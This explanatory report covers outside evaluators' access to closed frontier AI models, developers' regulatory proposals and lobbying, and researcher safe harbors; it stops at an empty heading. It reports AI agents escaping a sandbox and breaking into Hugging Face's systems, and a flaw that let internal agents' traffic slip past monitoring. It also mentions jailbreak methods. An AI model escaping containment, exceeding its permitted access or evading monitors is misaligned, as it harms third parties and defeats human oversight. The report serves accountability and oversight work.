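# AI developers' support for regulation and outside researchers' access to closed models

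## Closed models, outside evaluators and levels of access

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. These frontier developers also hold most of the evidence about whether the models are safe, including training records, internal test results and logs of what the models did when employees used them. Outsiders see only the finished product and whatever documents the developer chooses to publish. Leaders of several of these companies have asked governments to oversee their work, and some companies have begun to give outside evaluators access to their models. But the developer still usually decides who may examine a model, how deeply, and what they may publish, so anyone who wants to check its safety claims depends on its cooperation.

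Most of these models are closed. The developer of a closed model does not release its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. Outsiders can use the model only through the developer's products, such as a chat app, or through an API, which lets other software send the model requests and receive its answers. By contrast, anyone with enough computing power can download the weights of an open-weight model, examine its internal workings and retrain it without asking the developer.

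An ordinary account with a closed model gives access only to the current public version, with its safeguards on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of frontier developers, points out that a company may use certain dangerous systems only internally, or offer versions with fewer guardrails only to selected customers. Tests of the public version reveal little about these other systems.

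Safeguards also hide what the public model itself can do. When the model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, a tester with an ordinary account can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has been trained to withhold it. The difference matters because people keep finding ways around safeguards. Evaluators can learn more from a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that caps on the number of requests can leave a tester with too few answers for a statistically meaningful result.

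Researchers with only a customer account learn least about how the developer uses its own models. Developers now have AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) writing code, running experiments and monitoring other models, and the danger depends heavily on what those agents are permitted to do and how well they are monitored. In July 2026 OpenAI models undergoing internal testing escaped their sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A ChatGPT subscriber could not have examined the controls that failed. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) attribute the incident to the usual form of outside evaluation so far, in which evaluators test models through an API and never see the systems around them.

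### Who lets the evaluators in

An outside evaluator is any person or organization that tests a developer's models or checks its safety practices without being on its staff. The term covers people in very different positions.

Independent researchers with ordinary accounts use closed models on the same terms as any customer, and the developer can suspend them like any customer. Some useful research necessarily breaks the terms of use, such as testing whether a company notices when someone splits a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces and spreads them over several accounts. Brundage and colleagues note that a special research account wouldn't help here, because special treatment would spoil the test. Such researchers need protection from the consequences of breaking the terms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions proposals for a "safe harbor", a promise or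 law that shields researchers who follow set rules from lawsuits and account bans.

Contracted evaluators, such as the nonprofits METR and Apollo Research, work under an agreement with the developer and usually get access the public does not have, such as a model before its release, a helpful-only version or some internal documents. The developer chooses whom to invite and for how long. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues' paper on expanding access. The contracts are mostly confidential and negotiated case by case. A developer can end the relationship by not inviting the evaluator back, and some evaluators also depend on developers for funding. This gives developers some leverage, even if they never use it.

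Developers and evaluators describe outside assessments differently. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry's body, says its member firms use them "where appropriate" to confirm their own findings or supplement their expertise. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, publishes the principles it follows in every assessment. These build on a common standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations. Such standards let an evaluator turn down bad terms but can't make a developer offer good ones.

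Embedded evaluators work inside the company, usually in its offices, with access resembling an employee's. METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators. However, the developer making the commitment also controls the building and the computer accounts. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues suggest safeguards that include procedures for revoking an evaluator's access quickly. They also raise the possibility of exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes findings. Revoking access quickly is ordinary security practice, but an exit clause seems much harder to reconcile with independent scrutiny, since a developer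 would have most reason to use it when the findings were bad.

Government testing institutes have also mostly worked by agreement with developers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Under the terms described in Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may give the center models with reduced or removed safeguards, which is more access than most private evaluators get.

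A government tester's access to a model can depend on another government as well as on the developer. The Trump administration asked developers including OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release, then reversed itself in October 2026, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The American center has an independence problem. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which gives the center's current name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The public also can't easily judge the rules for this testing, because the White House finalized a voluntary framework in August 2026 but had not released the text when CBS News' *White House framework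 for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared the following month.

### Four levels of access

Evaluators given access to a closed model can see very different things, even with the same contract. The usual terms for these levels of access come from software testing. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) applied them to AI audits in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* and added the category of outside-the-box access.

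| Level | What the evaluator can see | A question it can answer that the row above cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Does the model give working instructions for a cyberattack when asked? (Published documents alone can't settle this.) |
| Gray-box | Also some internal information, such as output probabilities | How likely is a particular harmful answer that never appeared in testing? |
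| White-box | Weights, architecture and internal activations | Does the model internally register a user's politics, even when its answers look neutral? |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, logs, source code, internal documents, staff | Did the company follow its own rules before it released the model? |

The first three levels are cumulative. Outside-the-box access is separate from them, so an evaluator could read every internal memo without having any access to the weights, or the reverse.

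*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box testing should be the required minimum because it gives concrete evidence about the actual system and works regardless of how the developer built it. Such testing can show that a failure exists, but no finite number of questions can prove that there are none. Suppose an evaluator asks a model the same dangerous question 1,000 times and it refuses every time. If the tries are independent, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that the model complies less than about 0.3% of the time (because 0.997 to the power of 1,000 is roughly 0.05). That still allows up to about 3,000 harmful answers in a million tries, and the result applies only to that phrasing of the question.

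Output probabilities help with the first of these problems. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word or word fragment and then picking one. An evaluator who can see these numbers can take a specific harmful answer, multiply the probabilities along it, and get the chance of that exact text, even if it is one in ten million. (The catch is that the same harmful content can take a great many wordings.)

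With white-box access, an evaluator can compute gradients, which measure how small changes to an input would shift the model's output, and use them to work toward an input that defeats a safeguard instead of guessing at one. Outsiders have partly made up for lacking this access by building attacks on open models and then trying them on closed ones. Casper and colleagues report that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way.

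Their best example of what white-box access adds concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A black-box tester can pose as a conservative and then as a liberal, and compare the answers. A white-box tester can record the model's activations, the internal signals it produces while processing text, and train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't carrying that information forward, and so can't be tailoring its answers to it. This is evidence that a problem is absent, which is hard to get by sampling answers, but it isn't proof, because the classifier may just be poor. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found that how much each level of access improves an audit in practice depends on the task.

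The boundaries between the levels in the table vary between papers. Charnock and colleagues' paper on expanding access classifies both chain-of-thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, and helpful-only models as black-box, whereas Brundage and colleagues classify chain-of-thought as gray-box and helpful-only models as outside-the-box. Casper and colleagues also describe an intermediate form called de facto white-box access, where the evaluator can run any analysis on the model through an interface but can't copy the weights. An evaluation report should therefore list what the evaluators saw, because a phrase like "gray-box access" is too vague.

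### Testing a model, auditing a company, investigating an incident

People often use "evaluation" and "audit" for the same thing, which causes confusion about what a good result means.

Testing a model means measuring what it can do or tends to do. A typical conclusion would be that evaluators tested a model through an API for three weeks and found no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This conclusion applies to one version of one model under certain conditions. It does not cover the company's next model or the way its engineers use this one.

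Auditing a company's practices means checking its conduct against its own claims, the law or an accepted standard. An auditor might confirm that the company held a model back until it had passed the required tests. Deeper audits support more confidence, and there are proposals to grade audits by depth. Auditors need access to documents, staff and live systems as well as the model. During three weeks at Anthropic, for example, METR found that changing a single environment variable (a setting that programs read from their surroundings) caused the company's software to misclassify the traffic of its internal agents, which made it much less likely that anyone would monitor them. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The flaw was not in the model, and someone questioning the model through an API would almost certainly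 have missed it.

To investigate an incident, researchers need the transcripts of what the agents did, the version of the model that did it, and enough computing power to analyze both. After the Hugging Face breach, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, they worked on seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Findings made under such limits can be quite reliable on those questions, but they are not an audit of OpenAI's security, and a reader who took them for one would be too reassured or too alarmed.

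### Why developers restrict access

Developers have an obvious interest in avoiding embarrassment, but several of their reasons for caution hold up on inspection.

Trade secrets are the most familiar concern. A developer's advantage lies partly in its training data and methods, and outsiders can recover some of this with surprisingly little access. Researchers have used the output probabilities of closed models to work out details of their size and architecture. Even customers with plain API access can sometimes extract pieces of the training data, or distill the model, which means training a cheaper one on its answers. Evaluators who work for several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Embedding evaluators in a developer's office makes this worse, since they overhear conversations unrelated to the assessment.

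Security is arguably the weightier reason for limiting access, because a breach can harm the public as well as the company. A helpful-only model is useful to an evaluator because it doesn't refuse requests, and it would be just as useful to a criminal who stole the evaluator's password. Transcripts of internal tests may contain hazardous details about pathogens, and a full description of a safeguard would help someone get around it.

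Privacy and other laws limit what a developer may show even when it is willing. Training data and usage logs can contain personal information, and export controls may restrict what foreign nationals can see.

These are all reasons to control access carefully, but less clearly reasons to refuse it. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers while evaluators run their analyses, or have evaluators work on company laptops in a locked room. Banks and nuclear plants have hosted inspectors under comparable rules for decades, and certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised. Casper and colleagues argue that such measures could reduce the risk of leaks to about the level employees already pose. Employees may even pose a greater risk of spreading know-how, since AI companies often hire from each other.

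The technical alternatives to trusting people are less mature. OpenMined, which builds privacy-preserving software, has tested a system with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that lets each side keep its secrets during an evaluation. As of January 2026, they had tested it only on small models that were not in production. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what anyone has put in place.

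Besides protecting secrets, companies may have legal and reputational reasons to refuse access. An evaluator's notes can end up in court. A US federal judge, for example, ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on its data breach. Evaluators may also discover that a safeguard the company praised in public doesn't work. In the paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that this risk may deter companies from volunteering, but conclude that developers will largely have to accept it because the assessments are meant to find such problems. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a refusal protects the public or the company's reputation. To address this, Charnock and colleagues propose that developers grant any additional information an embedded evaluator requests unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and that they tell the evaluator the reason.

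## What AI company leaders asked of governments, and how they acted on bills

Between 2023 and 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each asked the US government for some outside check on their most capable models. Over the same years, their companies lobbied sometimes for and sometimes against bills that would have created such checks. The leaders' proposals differ in who would do the checking and whether anyone could stop a release. The main proposals up to September 2026 compare as follows.

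| Proposal | Who would check the models | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | A new federal agency and independent auditors | The agency, through licenses |
| Amodei, June 2026 | A federal agency, or private evaluators it authorizes | The government |
| Hassabis, July 2026 | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | The developer at first; later the body, whose tests a model would have to pass |
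| Amodei, September 2026 | Evaluators working inside each company | The developer, until governments act |
| Musk, September 2026 | Rival developers | Left open |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Internal teams, an outside auditor and a board committee | The developer |

### What the leaders proposed

Testifying before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in May 2023, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licenses. He also asked for safety standards, including tests for dangerous abilities such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control, and for mandatory audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in May 2025, however, he said that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for the American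 lead in AI.

Anthropic, by contrast, started with modest requests and added to them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore asked only for transparency, meaning that developers should publish their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents. By mid-2026 Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules, largely because of the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

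The essay proposes regulating AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft, which it certifies before they may fly. Developers would have to submit any model above a threshold of computing power to a qualified third party, which would test it for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, but only on those four grounds and with protections against political favoritism.

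Anthropic published a more detailed framework alongside the essay. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, each developer would have to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to it, and a rating and assignment system would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. The assignment system may be the most important detail, because a developer could no longer drop an evaluator for finding too many problems if someone else assigned the evaluator.

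The following month Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of overseer in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organization that polices US securities brokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Developers would at first share models voluntarily for up to 30 days before release. Once the body's tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the situation became serious enough.

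Hassabis's proposed overseer would depend on industry funding, an obvious weakness that his plan partly addresses. The board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source AI. The body would initially consult developers about its tests but would later write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. The plan leaves open who would appoint the board and what would happen if a large funder disliked a result. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the main split between the leaders was that Amodei wanted a federal agency able to block a release from its first day, whereas Hassabis wanted a body that would begin with voluntary reviews.

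Hassabis's competitors, including Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised his plan, according to Peers in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to have the body running before the end of 2026 (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing such a body by early September, before Amodei published his next essay, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*.

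In that essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the agents in the Hugging Face breach had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
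2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies. Altman made a similar commitment for OpenAI. Under these pledges, an embedded evaluator can learn a great deal but cannot order a change or delay a release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, made this point to Rubio-Licht (2026) for *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, arguing that outside testers can spot problems, but that companies also need a duty to fix them and someone outside has to hear about failed checks.

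The same week, Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX, suggested that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several leading Chinese developers let rivals test their models before release, Rubio-Licht reports. OpenAI and Anthropic tried a limited version of this in 2025, when each tested the other's public models. Rivals have the necessary skills and good reason to look hard for faults, but they also have reason to exaggerate what they find and to learn what they can about a competitor's methods. Testing by rivals would not help independent researchers, and the public would learn only what the companies chose to share.

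On September 29 President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new official term for AI. The signatories were Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train frontier models should have four layers of control:

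- internal monitoring of each model's capabilities and behavior
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems

The accord is voluntary, so a company that skipped the outside audit would break no law, and Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories and the administration read the accord differently. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, gave the president credit for companies accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The resemblance is fairly loose, since an outside auditor could satisfy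 the accord's third layer without getting access like an employee's.

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, named five elements that US legislation should contain: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a controlled pace of progress overall. On November 30, Altman and Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, developers would agree on those limits and raise them in steps, taking each step only if safeguards were adequate. Such a limit would be meaningful only if someone other than the developer measured the model and judged the safeguards, so it depends on outside access at least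 as much as a licensing system would.

### Two California bills

The companies' record on legislation is more mixed than these proposals suggest, especially in 2024. California's SB 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. California's attorney general could have sued companies that broke the rules. Independent audits were one of the three things Altman had asked the U.S. Senate for a year earlier.

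OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government, partly because they involve national security, and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Two former OpenAI researchers, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, replied in a public letter that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it when it was actually proposed. OpenAI rejected this description of its position. Kwon's argument is consistent with Altman's testimony, which asked for a federal agency, but Congress had no comparable bill close to passing at the time, so waiting for a federal law meant having no required audits for the foreseeable future.

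Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener with objections. Some of Meta's were about the open-weight models it was then releasing. Meta couldn't shut down other people's copies of these models, so it feared liability for things it couldn't prevent. This objection seems stronger than the general warning about innovation, because it identifies a duty that developers of open-weight models would have found hard to meet.

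In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it. It mainly asked that the state not be able to punish a company for inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred. It preferred to hold companies liable after a catastrophe, with the quality of their safety plans counting for or against them, and it wanted to drop a proposed new state agency. It argued that safety practices were changing too quickly for officials to prescribe them well. Wiener accepted many of the changes. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that Anthropic was not certain of this. Musk was the only head of a leading developer to back the bill publicly without asking for changes, though he called it a tough call. Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not people used them in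 risky settings.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was narrower and focused on published safety plans and incident reports. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it in September 2025. Anthropic said that a federal law would be better but that AI would keep advancing before Congress acted. According to Amodei, Anthropic also supported New York's RAISE Act and, in 2026, Illinois's SB 315.

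OpenAI did not openly oppose SB 53, but in August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat a company as complying with California's rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. OpenAI argued that companies should not have to meet several overlapping sets of requirements. Some of this overlap is real and wasteful, but the proposal would have let a company replace a binding state law with a voluntary agreement it had helped write.

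OpenAI also had a dispute with one of the bill's supporters. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, disclosed that OpenAI had subpoenaed him, demanding his private messages about SB 53 among other things. Kwon answered that the company wanted to know who was behind Encode's intervention in its lawsuit with Musk.

Google left most of the public argument over SB 53 to trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress, which it helps to fund and which opposed the bill. Meta called the finished law a positive step. Musk had supported SB 1047, but in December 2025 his company xAI went to court to challenge a separate California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argued that compliance would give away trade secrets and violate its right to free speech.

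### The fight over federal rules

Much of this lobbying is about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures, and suggested that companies would work voluntarily with the federal government in return. Google also asked for preemption. Soon afterward Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei opposed this, arguing that AI was moving too fast for a ten-year freeze and that Congress should set a national transparency standard, as CryptoSlate reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze from a budget bill.

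Anthropic's 2026 framework accepts federal preemption of state laws, provided that the federal rules are at least as strict as the laws they replace. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for "surgical" preemption that would still let states regulate matters such as child safety. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. The bill would have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic then promised to rewrite the wording that did so.

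OpenAI had by then changed its approach. In June 2026 it published a blueprint for federal regulation that would give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, a stronger role. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes the blueprint for presenting its duties as a list when some can't work until others are in place. This is a practical problem for outside evaluation, because a law that requires assessments next year achieves little if nobody has decided what a good assessment is or who is qualified to do one.

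In September OpenAI went further and asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including independent assessment and pre-deployment evaluations of models, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was also the leading company most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee.

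Days later OpenAI backed part of a bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had introduced in July with cosponsors from both parties. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told the sponsors that the company could support the bill's requirement for independent assessment of frontier developers. Sina Finance's *OpenAI支持国会两党AI安全法案，首次赞成强制引入第三方* (2026), a Chinese news item, described this as the first time OpenAI had publicly supported a federal mandate for third-party safety assessments. Altman had asked for compulsory audits in 2023, but this time OpenAI was supporting a provision that members of Congress could vote on.

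The bill's sponsors wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This gave OpenAI another possible reason to support the bill, so we can't tell from its support how much it wanted either the audits or a single national rule.

### Money in elections

Writing a letter takes little effort, so spending is probably a better guide to what companies and their executives care about. Even people who signed the same accord have funded different aims.

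Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that may raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Brockman. The group wants one national framework for AI and opposes candidates who favor stricter state rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. These donations were personal, not OpenAI's, but Brockman is the company's president, and a year later he co-wrote its proposal to limit superintelligence.

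Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into super PACs to help candidates friendly to the AI industry in state elections. Google has not set up a comparable AI group of its own. Google and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and Altman personally gave the same amount. Musk spent over $250 million in the 2024 election, far more than any of them, but mostly to elect Trump rather than to influence AI legislation.

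### Which explanation fits the conduct

People who follow the industry disagree about why its leaders ask for regulation. Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley see an attempt to lock in the leading companies' advantage. The investor Gavin Baker thought that Amodei was surely sincere and that his proposals would also be good for Anthropic's business. As Baker's view suggests, leaders can have several motives at once, so it is more useful to ask what each motive would lead a company to do.

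Most of the proposals would spare small developers, which is hard to square with the simple theory that AI companies support regulation to burden smaller rivals. A company with that aim would ask for rules that reach small developers and have high fixed costs. Hassabis would instead exempt startups and universities whose models fall below the frontier, and Amodei would regulate only models above a threshold of computing power. SB 1047 also left small developers alone, and OpenAI, Google and Meta objected to it anyway.

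A better version of the argument concerns competitors that are only slightly behind. Hassabis's tests would apply to frontier models from any country, including open-weight ones, and models would eventually have to pass them to enter the US market. Many American businesses use cheap Chinese open-weight models. A rule that kept those models out would help the companies that sell closed ones, and a negotiated slowdown could freeze the current leaders in place, as Olson notes. These advantages are real, and lawmakers should consider them when they decide who sets the tests. But the rules would benefit the leading developers whatever their reasons for proposing them.

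A preference for one federal rule better explains OpenAI's letters about both California bills and its support for the FRONTIER Act's audits. It is also consistent with Google's request for preemption. It fits less well with the spring of 2025, when OpenAI asked for relief from state laws while offering only voluntary cooperation, and Altman spoke against approval before release. OpenAI seems to have wanted a single, light rule at that time. The explanation fits Anthropic poorly, because the company supported three state laws and fought the ten-year freeze.

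If public relations were the main motive, we would expect companies to support regulation in general, make voluntary pledges soon after bad news, and resist bills with real enforcement. OpenAI's record from 2023 to 2025 largely fits this pattern, apart from the pledges. The White House Accord also fits well, since it followed months of reports about AI agents breaking into outside systems and left companies to police themselves. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Zuckerberg stressed at the signing that the public needed confidence in the technology. Public relations would easily explain Meta's conduct, because it signed a voluntary accord and paid for campaigns against stricter state rules. OpenAI's support for compulsory audits in 2026 is some evidence that public relations was not the only motive. That evidence is weaker because the president was publicly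 resisting new AI safety rules, so OpenAI may have thought the bill unlikely to pass.

Sincere concern should lead a company to accept burdens that its rivals don't yet face, and to support imperfect bills. Anthropic comes closest, having committed to embedded evaluators before anyone required it to, endorsed state laws that applied to itself, and paid to support candidates who wanted more regulation. It also tried to remove SB 1047's provisions for enforcement before harm occurred. That counts somewhat against it, although Amodei's argument that nobody yet knew what to require was reasonable in 2024.

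Even Anthropic's sacrifices are hard to interpret, because it benefits from a reputation for safety. In his November essay, Amodei describes recruits who chose Anthropic for its responsible practices, reports a similar effect with customers, and presents this as a way of pushing competitors to adopt the same practices. He may well be right that the pressure works. But the appeal to recruits and customers also means that a pledge can be both sincere and profitable, so cases where evaluators find a problem that delays an important release will be more informative.

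A federal bill that requires strict audits and leaves stronger state laws in force would be a good test of OpenAI's priorities. The company should support such a bill if it mainly wants the audits, but would have little reason to if it mainly wants a single national rule.

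## Researchers without a contract and the 2024 safe harbor letter

The embedded evaluators that Amodei and Altman have promised will come from a handful of organizations, but most people who test closed models have no agreement with the developer. They are academics, journalists, artists and security specialists who use ordinary accounts. Some of their findings have been important. For example, outsiders showed that people could get around GPT-4's safeguards by writing in languages with little training text, and that customers could remove the safeguards by retraining the model through OpenAI's API.

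*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) cites both findings and argues that developers' rules discourage this kind of work. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Its 23 authors released it in March 2024 along with an open letter to AI companies, which more than 350 researchers and advocates signed. The signers asked companies to promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and not to close those people's accounts.

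### How the rules deter testing

Every customer accepts a developer's terms of service, which include a usage policy that usually forbids jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and requests for material such as malware or hate speech. But a researcher who wants to know whether a model will write malware has to ask it to do so. To the company, this looks much like a criminal's request, and the terms let it close the account without giving a reason.

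Several of the people who wrote the paper point out, in a statement for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, that researchers often need the same account for other work, so the risk of a ban may be enough to deter them.

The best-documented case involves the image generator company Midjourney. In January 2024 the artist Reid Southen and the AI critic Gary Marcus reported that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted images. The company repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, which soon cost him hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses to stop banned users from returning. Midjourney wrote in its terms that if users knowingly infringed someone's copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You." Southen later co-wrote the safe harbor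 paper with 22 others.

Longpre and colleagues also knew of suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. This makes it hard to judge how common suspensions were or whether the companies had good reasons for some of them. Longpre and colleagues describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. They also acknowledge that their evidence comes from informal discussions among people who chose to do this research, which leaves out anyone too worried to start.

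According to these discussions, the uncertainty also changes what researchers study and share. Some wait until others have tried a method without getting into trouble. Some test milder attacks than they think the risk warrants, or share a sensitive finding only with close contacts. Many work on Meta's open-weight Llama models because they can run them on their own computers, where nobody can suspend their access. That research is useful, but it doesn't show whether the safeguards on the most widely used closed products work.

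Researchers could also be sued under US law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorization or goes beyond the access they were given. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Some violations of either law are crimes. It is unsettled how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to someone who only types a clever prompt.

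The paper's examples of actual legal threats come mostly from older disputes over software security. The closest AI example is OpenAI's response to a copyright lawsuit by The New York Times, which OpenAI accused of hacking ChatGPT to produce its evidence. The Times was suing OpenAI for money, so its position was very different from an academic's, but a university lawyer could still reasonably conclude that a developer might describe unwelcome prompting as hacking.

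### What the comparison of companies found

In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies, not including xAI. None had a full safe harbor for research on how its models behave.

| Company | Researcher access program | Legal safe harbor | Explains how it enforces its rules | Gives reasons when it acts | Allows appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Partial | Yes | No | Partial |
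| Anthropic | Partial | Partial | Yes | No | No |
| Google | No | No | No | Partial | No |
| Meta | Yes | Partial | No | No | No |
| Cohere | Yes | Partial | No | No | No |
| Inflection | No | No | No | Partial | Partial |
| Midjourney | No | No | No | No | Partial |

Most of the partial safe harbors protected only conventional security research, such as finding a way into another customer's account, and not research showing that a model gives dangerous medical advice or helps to plan an attack. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which leaves little protection for a researcher whose findings embarrass the company. Cohere allowed adversarial attacks on its model if the tester reported harmful results immediately, but made no explicit legal promise.

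OpenAI offered researchers free credits, which helps because large tests are expensive. But the companies chose who got into their access programs and often didn't tell applicants they had been rejected. Researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants get in.

### The two safe harbors

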